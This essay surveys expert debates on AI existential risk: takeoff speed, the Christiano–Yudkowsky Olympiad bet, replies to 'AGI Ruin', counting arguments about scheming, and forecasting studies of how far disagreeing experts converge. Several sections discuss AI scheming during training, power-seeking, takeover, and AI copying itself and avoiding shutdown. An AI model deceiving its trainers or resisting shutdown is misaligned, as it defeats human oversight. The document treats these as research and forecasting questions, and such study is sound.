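Christiano had explained his view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", which includes a test that anyone with economic statistics could apply. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent, the essay's figure for present growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore mean about four years of growth at roughly six times the present rate.

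He expected this because a slightly worse version of any technology usually comes first, and people pay for it. He argued that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform the world, because the profits from those six months would have been enormous.

The transcript of 14 September 2021, by Yudkowsky and Christiano, begins with Yudkowsky's running commentary on the essay. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought world output was a poor measure of what AI can do, because law and bureaucracy keep output on its trend. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then had to wait for officials. AI that could build houses would run into the same rules that stop people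 from building them. Only an AI powerful enough to get around these barriers would push the economy off its trend, and by then it would be too late to collect statistics.

Yudkowsky also denied that an AI with 95 percent of the ingredients must have 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. He noted that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon, and that a year before Bitcoin, no currency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. When Christiano wrote that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, Yudkowsky compared the change to a nuclear chain reaction. Over 10,000 generations, a neutron population shrinks to about a 22,000th of its size if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows about 22,000-fold if each produces 1.001. He thought there may well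 be a mediocre stage, but that it could last only a month or an hour.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument that evolution had not selected apes for usefulness, so their usefulness could jump by accident, whereas AI companies work on usefulness directly and should improve it steadily. Yudkowsky replied that, even if by accident, a small change to a chimpanzee's brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants, so designs that generalise that widely must exist, and AI developers might find one. He was right that such designs exist, but their existence doesn't show how soon anyone will find one, or whether cheaper and shallower systems will have spread through the economy by then. Yudkowsky also complained that the essay never described a concrete AI that could double the world economy in four years while nobody built anything more dangerous.

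They also disagreed about past cases. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 20 September, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump had come with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of the quality of chess programs over time, and to say whether the arrival of neural networks would be a noticeable jump on it.

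The dispute matters for safety because a slow takeoff would give people years of powerful but survivable AI to learn from. Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the time well. He cited Covid, when rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including the world economy doubling in four years and a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended. They also couldn't find a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be settled in time.

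Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their forecasts from early 2022. Christiano gave less than 8 percent to an AI winning gold at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. The AI had to exist before the contest and meet the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI developers. Christiano also gave less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, which would usually be number 6. He thought silver or bronze much more likely, at perhaps 20 percent, and said that neither would count in Yudkowsky's favor.

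The bet's wording did not make clear whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year. Yudkowsky had objected to the Grand Challenge's rule that the AI must be open source before the first day of the contest, and had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025". Christiano explained on the page of a public prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The bet would have resolved differently under the two readings if the first capable system had appeared in autumn 2025.

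In July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also announced a gold-level result. The market resolved to yes, and according to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed it.

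Yudkowsky had therefore won. He had given an AI winning gold a probability of at least 16 percent, and Christiano had given it 8 percent. (Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 because no higher number was on record.) Under Bayes' rule, the weight of the evidence is the ratio of these probabilities, which is 2. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and someone who had given Yudkowsky's view a 10 percent chance of being the better one should raise it to 18 percent. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1.

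Moving from even odds to 99 percent would take seven independent results of this strength, all favoring the same side. Even a factor of 2 overstates the evidence, because it compares two guesses that each man made after a few hours' thought. If there was only a one in four chance that the guesses reflected the men's general views of AI, and either view would otherwise have led to a guess of 12 percent, the probabilities become 13 and 11 percent. Even odds then move only to 54 percent. Christiano had at first written that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. After a commenter called this far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, he moved the sentence to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much.

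He had also said in advance that he would learn little about takeoff from the result. Few people had invested in theorem-proving AI, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and a jump in a neglected field is compatible with steady progress in crowded ones. He still expected it to change his views somewhat. If an AI won gold, he wrote, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, roughly doubling the odds in each case.

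A medal is a noisy measure. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, pointed out that most of the problems in some years can be solved by mechanical methods. In 2015, a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving the last problem. Wei said that OpenAI had not used such a narrow method. If so, the way the model won is more informative about AI than the medal, but neither man had given a probability for a model winning that way.

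Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that all the models that reached gold in 2025 failed problem 6. Yudkowsky had made no forecast on that question, so the result gave Christiano no advantage over him.

### "AGI Ruin" and two replies

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, which gives 43 numbered reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He opens by apologizing that it is a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which he preferred to publishing nothing.

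Christiano answered the same month with a list of his own agreements and disagreements. He accepted that AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. His general complaint was that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but stated his conclusions far more confidently than the arguments allowed. Eight members of the DeepMind alignment team, speaking for themselves and not for DeepMind, then rated all 43 of Yudkowsky's points from "agree" to "disagree" and published the table with their comments.

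| Yudkowsky's point | Christiano's reply | DeepMind team members |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment must work on the first critical try | True, but people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it | Several mostly agreed; two of them called the point misleading and cited Christiano |
| Somebody must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a deadly one | AI can lower the risk in many smaller ways, such as by helping with alignment research | One of the four points they disagreed with most |
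| No plan that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | Checking a plan is often easier than producing it | Divided |
| Clever AIs set against each other will act as one | Training can select AIs that compete | Divided |

The team agreed most with nine points, many of them about AI itself. They accepted that AI can surpass human ability, that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal does not reliably give it that goal. They disagreed most with four points, mainly about what people can do in response. For example, Yudkowsky held that a world that survives would probably have a plan by now. One team member answered that either there was a plan or many surviving worlds don't have one. The team was divided on another sixteen points.

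Eight people can accept so much of the list and still work on alignment because people who agree with a statement can disagree about what follows from it. Yudkowsky argued that "corrigibility", a system's willingness to let people correct it, conflicts with the way any mind that single-mindedly pursues results works. The team largely agreed, but one member thought people could avoid building minds of that kind. The team later wished it had replaced its single scale with two ratings, one for agreement with the statement and one for how much risk the statement implies. It also sorted each row by degree of agreement, so readers cannot tell whether the same few people agreed throughout.

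The comments were probably more useful than the ratings, since the team used them to list the questions its own disagreements depended on. One was whether AI will become useful for alignment research before or after it becomes good at deceiving people. Others were whether developers will know how capable their models are, and whether countries can cooperate well enough to enforce a halt without some powerful new technology.

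Four years later, people were still assessing the list. One of the nine points that the team had largely accepted was that an AI trained for some tasks also becomes good at tasks nobody wants it to be good at, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post, judged this wrong in practice, because companies were spending billions on training for particular skills and their models improved at those skills much faster than at everything else. A commenter objected that nobody can push a model far ahead in one valuable skill without improving it at nearly all of them, and that training for software development is hardly reassuring, because software development speeds up AI research. Both sides agreed that knowing how much of the gain from training on software carries over to other work would settle the question. They assumed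 that the AI companies had measured this, but the companies have not published the results.

### The counting argument

Other researchers attacked the case for alarm from inside the field. They concentrated on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later pursue goals of its own. Joe Carlsmith, a safety researcher, had written a long report on the possibility, and one of its central arguments goes like this:

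1. Training favours models that earn high reward.
2. A model that earns it honestly has to have fairly specific goals, close to what its trainers reward.
3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour for now will help it reach whatever it wants later.
4. So there are more possible schemers than honest models among those that earn high reward.
5. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

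Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected to the last step, which treats every possible model as equally likely. They showed with a parody of the argument that this cannot be right for neural networks. There are vastly more ways to memorise a set of training examples than to learn the pattern behind them, so by the same reasoning networks should never learn patterns, though they do.

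One of their examples is a network that researchers trained on 992 sums of numbers with up to four digits. Such a sum can have 19,999 different values, so a rule picked at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get the next sum right about once in 20,000 tries, and the next ten all right about once in 10^43. Real networks instead learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions also exist by deliberately training networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids these networks, even though many of them lie close to the good ones.

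Belrose and Pope also doubted that an AI has a goal stored apart from its habits. They imagined a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argued that if the system searched harder, it would find plans that fool the second program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but would not start to blackmail the hospital's managers. They concluded that the chance that scheming would arise by itself in future AI was perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

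Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training picks a setting of a network's internal numbers, and far more settings produce a simple behaviour than a complicated one. As a rough comparison, suppose a computer program is written as 100 ones and zeros. A rule that takes 20 digits to write leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs carry it out. A rule that takes 30 digits leaves 70 free, so only about a thousandth as many programs carry it out. Counting settings predicts that networks will learn to add, because addition is a simple rule. The parody therefore no longer shows that counting arguments are worthless.

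It is harder to say whether such a count favours schemers. Byrnes argued that it does, because a design that takes its goal from whatever is already in memory is shorter to specify than one whose goal is to be helpful. Once an AI is clever enough to scheme, any goal will get it through training. A critic pointed to an experiment in which a program learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the fault. Byrnes thought this showed little, since a program that simple cannot scheme. He accepted that deception takes extra computing, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts against scheming, though perhaps only by a tiny amount.

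Belrose and Pope were right that "more kinds of schemer" does not imply "probably a schemer" without a view about what training favours. Carlsmith seems to have partly agreed. He told them that he relied more on a vaguer version of the argument, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and so the possibility deserves real weight, and he admitted that this was "not especially principled". But refuting an argument for scheming does not provide evidence against scheming, and a figure of 0.1 percent needs such evidence. Belrose and Pope only sketched it briefly and promised a fuller treatment later.

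Shah, who now heads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, has settled on a position between the two sides. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophically wrong goals arise by default, but he finds the suggestive arguments strong enough to justify a lot of work on preventing such goals. The dispute was still going on in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* restated the argument and linked to its critics.

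### Turner and his theorems

Alex Turner, who had criticized both sides of the coffee-robot debate, agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting arguments did not really support fears of AI scheming. His view carries particular weight because he had proved some of the best-known mathematical results on why AI might seek power.

To see the idea behind the theorems, suppose an agent can enter a room with one exit or a room with three, and each exit leads to a different prize. If its preferences among the four prizes are random, its favourite is through the room with three exits three times out of four. So for most possible goals, the best first move is the one that keeps more options open. Staying switched on and gathering resources also keep options open, so many readers took the theorems as evidence that real AI systems would try to do both.

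Turner came to think this was a misuse of his work. The theorems describe the best possible way of pursuing a goal, with goals drawn from a wide range. Developers don't draw goals at random, and training doesn't produce systems that pursue them perfectly. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, and the resulting system need not seek reward or pursue anything consistently. The mathematics remains correct, but it can't predict how a trained system will act without an account of what training produces. Turner thought the mistake also mattered outside the field, because by 2024 activists and lobbyists were asking for new laws in Washington, and he believed some of their proposals rested on unsound arguments.

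### What moved people

Most of the recorded revisions are small, and most came after someone looked at details. Christiano raised his probability of an AI winning Olympiad gold from 4 to 8 percent after he looked up past problems and the scores needed for medals. A reader who had grudgingly rated Belrose and Pope's essay +9 lowered the rating to +1 because of Byrnes's comment. Looking back on the DeepMind survey after a year of progress in AI governance, its organiser felt somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. She also noted that, so far, models were becoming useful for alignment slightly faster than they were becoming good at deception.

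The larger positions barely changed. Christiano and Yudkowsky report that in October 2021 Yudkowsky called one result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he said that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from very little play, seemed to falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Christiano did not give up that view, but by April 2026 he put the chance of a slow takeoff, as he defined it, at only 40 percent, according to a commenter who had just spoken to him.

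One reason for the stalemate is that Yudkowsky's view allows almost anything to happen before the end, so ordinary progress counts against it only gradually. Suppose a believer in sudden takeoff thinks AI's yearly economic impact just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. If the impact passes $1 billion without a sudden takeoff, a third of those possibilities are ruled out. The odds then shift by a factor of 1.5 toward someone who had always expected the impact to get that far, and by a total factor of 3 once it passes $100 billion. A factor of 3 is a little more than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad, but the two sides never agreed on the starting range needed to calculate it.

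The bet took more than three years to settle. When it was settled, one reader commented that he had lost track of the two men's underlying disagreement.

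## Experiments in getting disagreeing experts to converge, 2022 to 2025

Christiano and Yudkowsky had to negotiate their own bet, and they learned little about each other's reasons from its result. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, used a more systematic method. It recruited people who disagreed about the danger from AI, had them argue with one another, and recorded their estimates of that danger before and after.

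### The tournament

From June to October 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about several threats to humanity, including nuclear war, biological risks and AI. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and FRI gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI:

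| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts also gave higher extinction estimates than the superforecasters for the other threats, but the gap was much wider for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, but this did not bring their extinction estimates together.

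Several people doubted the test had been fair. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI, and thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a clever person to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote that people commented less and less as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted arguing his own side badly. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had nearly forgotten intelligent people could think recent AI progress was mostly hype, and he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed.

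### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

FRI designed a second study partly to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle the matter. Each side had eleven people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved the domain experts in this group.

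The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. The two sides then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with somebody from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when people became combative. FRI paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

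Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world population below one million or annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

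Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected following the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 percent to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown now looked more likely. Only one of the six mentioned reconsidering part of the argument itself, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell slightly.

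### Did they misunderstand each other?

Eight weeks of discussion should have helped if the two sides had merely misunderstood each other. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would need many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical and lacked real examples. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned participants feared fast progress, careless companies and AI systems that seek power as a means to other goals. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement, but accept that deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

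A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's view left out the first claim on that group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because this claim reverses the sceptics' favourite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Suppose five independent events each have a 50 percent chance. The probability of extinction is about 3 percent if extinction needs all five, but about 97 percent if survival does. The two groups could agree on every step and still reach opposite extremes, depending on which outcome they treated as the default.

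The strict definition of catastrophe did not explain the gap either. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1 percent.

### How to score a crux

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon, in which case events before 2030 should bring their views closer. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and chose four for people to work on for an hour.

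It ranked the cruxes partly by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn about the larger question from the answer to a smaller one. A good crux has a possible answer that would change the person's estimate and is not too unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public page with the study's data and code, has an example of a useless crux. A sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk from AI at 3 percent. She thought a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people had a 15 percent chance of happening before 2030. Her estimate of the risk from AI would have stayed at 3 percent either way, so the question scored zero for her.

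Now suppose that such an attack would have raised her estimate to 10 percent. Her estimate without the attack, x, then follows from the other figures, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to what she believes today:

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × x = 3%

This gives x = 1.5% / 0.85, or about 1.8%. She would have contradicted herself if she had said that the attack would alarm her but that its absence wouldn't reassure her at all.

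The score compares her uncertainty before and after she learns the answer. FRI's published examples fit the standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, with logarithms to base 10:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Eve's uncertainty at 3 percent is 0.0585. After she learns the answer to the cyberattack question, it would be H(10%) with probability 0.15 and H(1.8%) with probability 0.85, which averages 0.0539. The value of information is the difference, about 0.0046. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.0585 of her uncertainty, so the cyberattack question would give her about 8 percent of the most she could learn. FRI used logarithms because it thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than a move from 15 to 18 percent.

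The same arithmetic limits how much any sceptic can expect to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent cannot consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because that possibility alone would put their current estimate above 0.1 percent. The sceptics' low expected movement therefore partly results from their starting point and is weak evidence of how open-minded they were.

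### What would change their minds

For half the concerned participants, the best question in the set was worth at least 5 percent of the maximum, and for half the sceptics at least 9.5 percent. But the two groups needed different questions. These are some of the median answers, which compare with starting estimates of 25 percent for the concerned group and 0.10 percent for the sceptics:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
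|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
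| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One such question was whether three of five researchers (Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares) would become much less worried. If they did, the concerned group would too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their views at all. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they hadn't already convinced him, he saw no reason to follow them when they changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign of surprising new evidence, though participants who simply deferred to their peers would have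 given the same answers.

The answer to a question like this can widen a disagreement. A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30 percent, and would lower that to 15 if the researchers changed their minds and raise it to about 34 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at practically zero either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the gap between them would most likely widen.

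The METR question did best at bringing people together, and some version of it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Even so, it was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. For example, Blake, a sceptic, was at 0.2 percent and Yael was at 22.9 percent. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent. Blake thought the finding was 15 percent likely and Yael thought it was 31.5 percent likely, which FRI blended into 22 percent. With that figure, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7.

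This convergence depends on the blending. With Yael's own figure of 31.5 percent, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect their estimate to move in a known direction. The gap shrinks only to the extent that Blake is right about METR finding nothing.

Some of the most familiar topics in public debate were not cruxes. In both groups, the median person would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the US economy grows by at least 4 percent a year, whether the government requires tests of AI systems before their release, or whether the issue divides Democrats from Republicans. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave it 2 percent. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten of the 22 thought it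 would be a sign of more danger, eight of less, and four of neither. It could mean that people had built powerful AI and kept it under control, or that AI had become powerful enough to escape control.

FRI found that no single question it tried would settle much of the disagreement, but it did not ask how people would react if several of these events happened together. The study had only 22 participants, and most of the rankings were too uncertain to separate one question from the next.

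### The next thousand years

The groups agreed far more about the distant future. Both expected AI that outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking to arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 among the concerned. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale:

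| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up to 100. Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30. The groups differed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said never.

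The sceptics expected such a long delay between powerful AI and AI in charge because they thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20 percent chance, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent, that people would build powerful AI by 2100 and then not use it widely, either because of its cost or by deliberate decision. Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or get people to act for it, and that human-level AI would speed up research on its successors.

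So "sceptic" is a slightly misleading name. Several of these people called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance. But the agreement is weaker than it appears, because the wider set of outcomes groups a miserable but living population with extinction, and no forecaster has a track record with forecasts for the year 3023.

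### Deeper habits of thought

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the dispute is not about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One thought it followed from the positions themselves, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to supply an argument. Another replied that this doesn't make the argument any better, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. He wrote that if such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their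 good predictions, it very likely isn't good enough.

That objection would be stronger if the superforecasters had earned their reputation on similar questions. In one large competition that helped establish it, questions were open for an average of 214 days. Nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to forecasts 77 years ahead, and many participants on both sides acknowledged this uncertainty about their own forecasts.

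Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't often end with one side converting to the other's view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anybody's beliefs had shifted. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory had "evolved a bit". On that evidence, the AI dispute may be less unusual than it seems. FRI's team later published its study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), and the subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

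### Checking the short-range forecasts

Some of the tournament's questions about AI have since been settled. The experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI models reached that level in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress more generally. The superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7 percent to AI test results that later occurred.

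This counts against the sceptics. Several of them argued in 2023 that new technology takes longer than its enthusiasts expect, but on these questions it took less time. These results do not show that the experts were right about extinction. The experts were also wrong about the pace of AI, though by less. And how soon an AI will solve hard mathematics problems is separate from the main points in dispute, such as whether AI will develop dangerous goals and whether people will respond in time.

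Participants in the 2023 study had predicted that such results would barely change their estimates. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030, and at 0.10 percent if it did not. The concerned group would be slightly less worried if AI solved them, putting the risk at 20 percent rather than about 24 percent.

Even if someone treats the short-range results as a test of the extinction estimates, the resulting change is small compared with the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent. Giving equal weight to the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent produces an average of 1.7 percent. If the results persuade that person to trust the experts five times as much as the superforecasters, the average rises to about 2.6 percent. That increase is noticeable, but it assumes that skill at predicting test scores carries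 over to predicting human extinction. FRI asked how much a good record in 2030 should count towards forecasts for 2100, but did not answer.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues tried to map the same dispute as FRI without talking to anybody, whereas FRI had to bring its disputants together and pay them for weeks. In the September 2026 version of their study, they used language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and early 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

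A DeepSeek model and one of Anthropic's Claude models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and GPT-4.1 merged their work. The models also added premises that a guest had assumed but not stated. The team then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, making 9,222 pairs, and dropped 40 in which both came from the same person. In 7,526 of the remaining pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.

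For each pair, the models looked for premises on which the two guests contradicted each other, and marked a disagreement as a "root" if it did not depend on any of the others. For example, the three roots for Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the long history of defences catching up with attacks applies when there is no second chance. Their four other disagreements follow from the one about gradual improvement.

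The team compared each kind of premise's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises people used.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causes and forecasts together make up about two thirds of the roots, but the mix varies between arguments about AI. Forecasts alone account for nearly half in arguments about jobs. Values seem to matter more than expected in arguments about friendship and love between people and machines, though there were too few conclusions to be sure.

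FRI also found that its participants differed mainly over what AI would do and how the world would react. It is encouraging that two such different methods gave similar results, but each has limitations. The podcast has one host, who picks the guests. Its 7,526 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so one opinion can count dozens of times. When the team allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, the plausible range for the excess of causal disagreements was 6 to 17 percentage points. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests that the models extracted arguments reliably, but it doesn't test how they classified the disagreements.

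The low share for facts may also be less informative than it looks. People who want to persuade an audience tend to pick facts that the audience will accept, so guests would probably dispute few of them. The study covers only the reasons that guests gave, or seemed to take for granted, in public, and a guest motivated by loyalty to an employer or dislike of the other camp won't usually say so. FRI noticed that people differ in how far they trust a long argument, but none of the study's five kinds of premise covers that difference. The pessimists on the podcast did use slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.9 premises compared with 5.5 for the optimists.

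### Who moves after one evening

Most of the people in these studies had already made up their minds when they joined. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to a more mixed audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 more answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and then took questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people, 89 answered both times.

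| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. People who knew little about the subject moved most and gained the most confidence in their answers. Before the talk, how much people had heard about the subject made no clear difference to their estimates. Among the AI researchers Field surveyed, by contrast, those who knew least about safety were the least worried. The most likely reason for the difference is that people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are already inclined to worry.

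The study is a weak test of whether Soares's arguments are any good. He was both the speaker and a co-author. No comparison group heard a sceptic speak for the same length of time, and nobody polled the audience again a month later. People who have just listened to a persuasive talk may also feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll.

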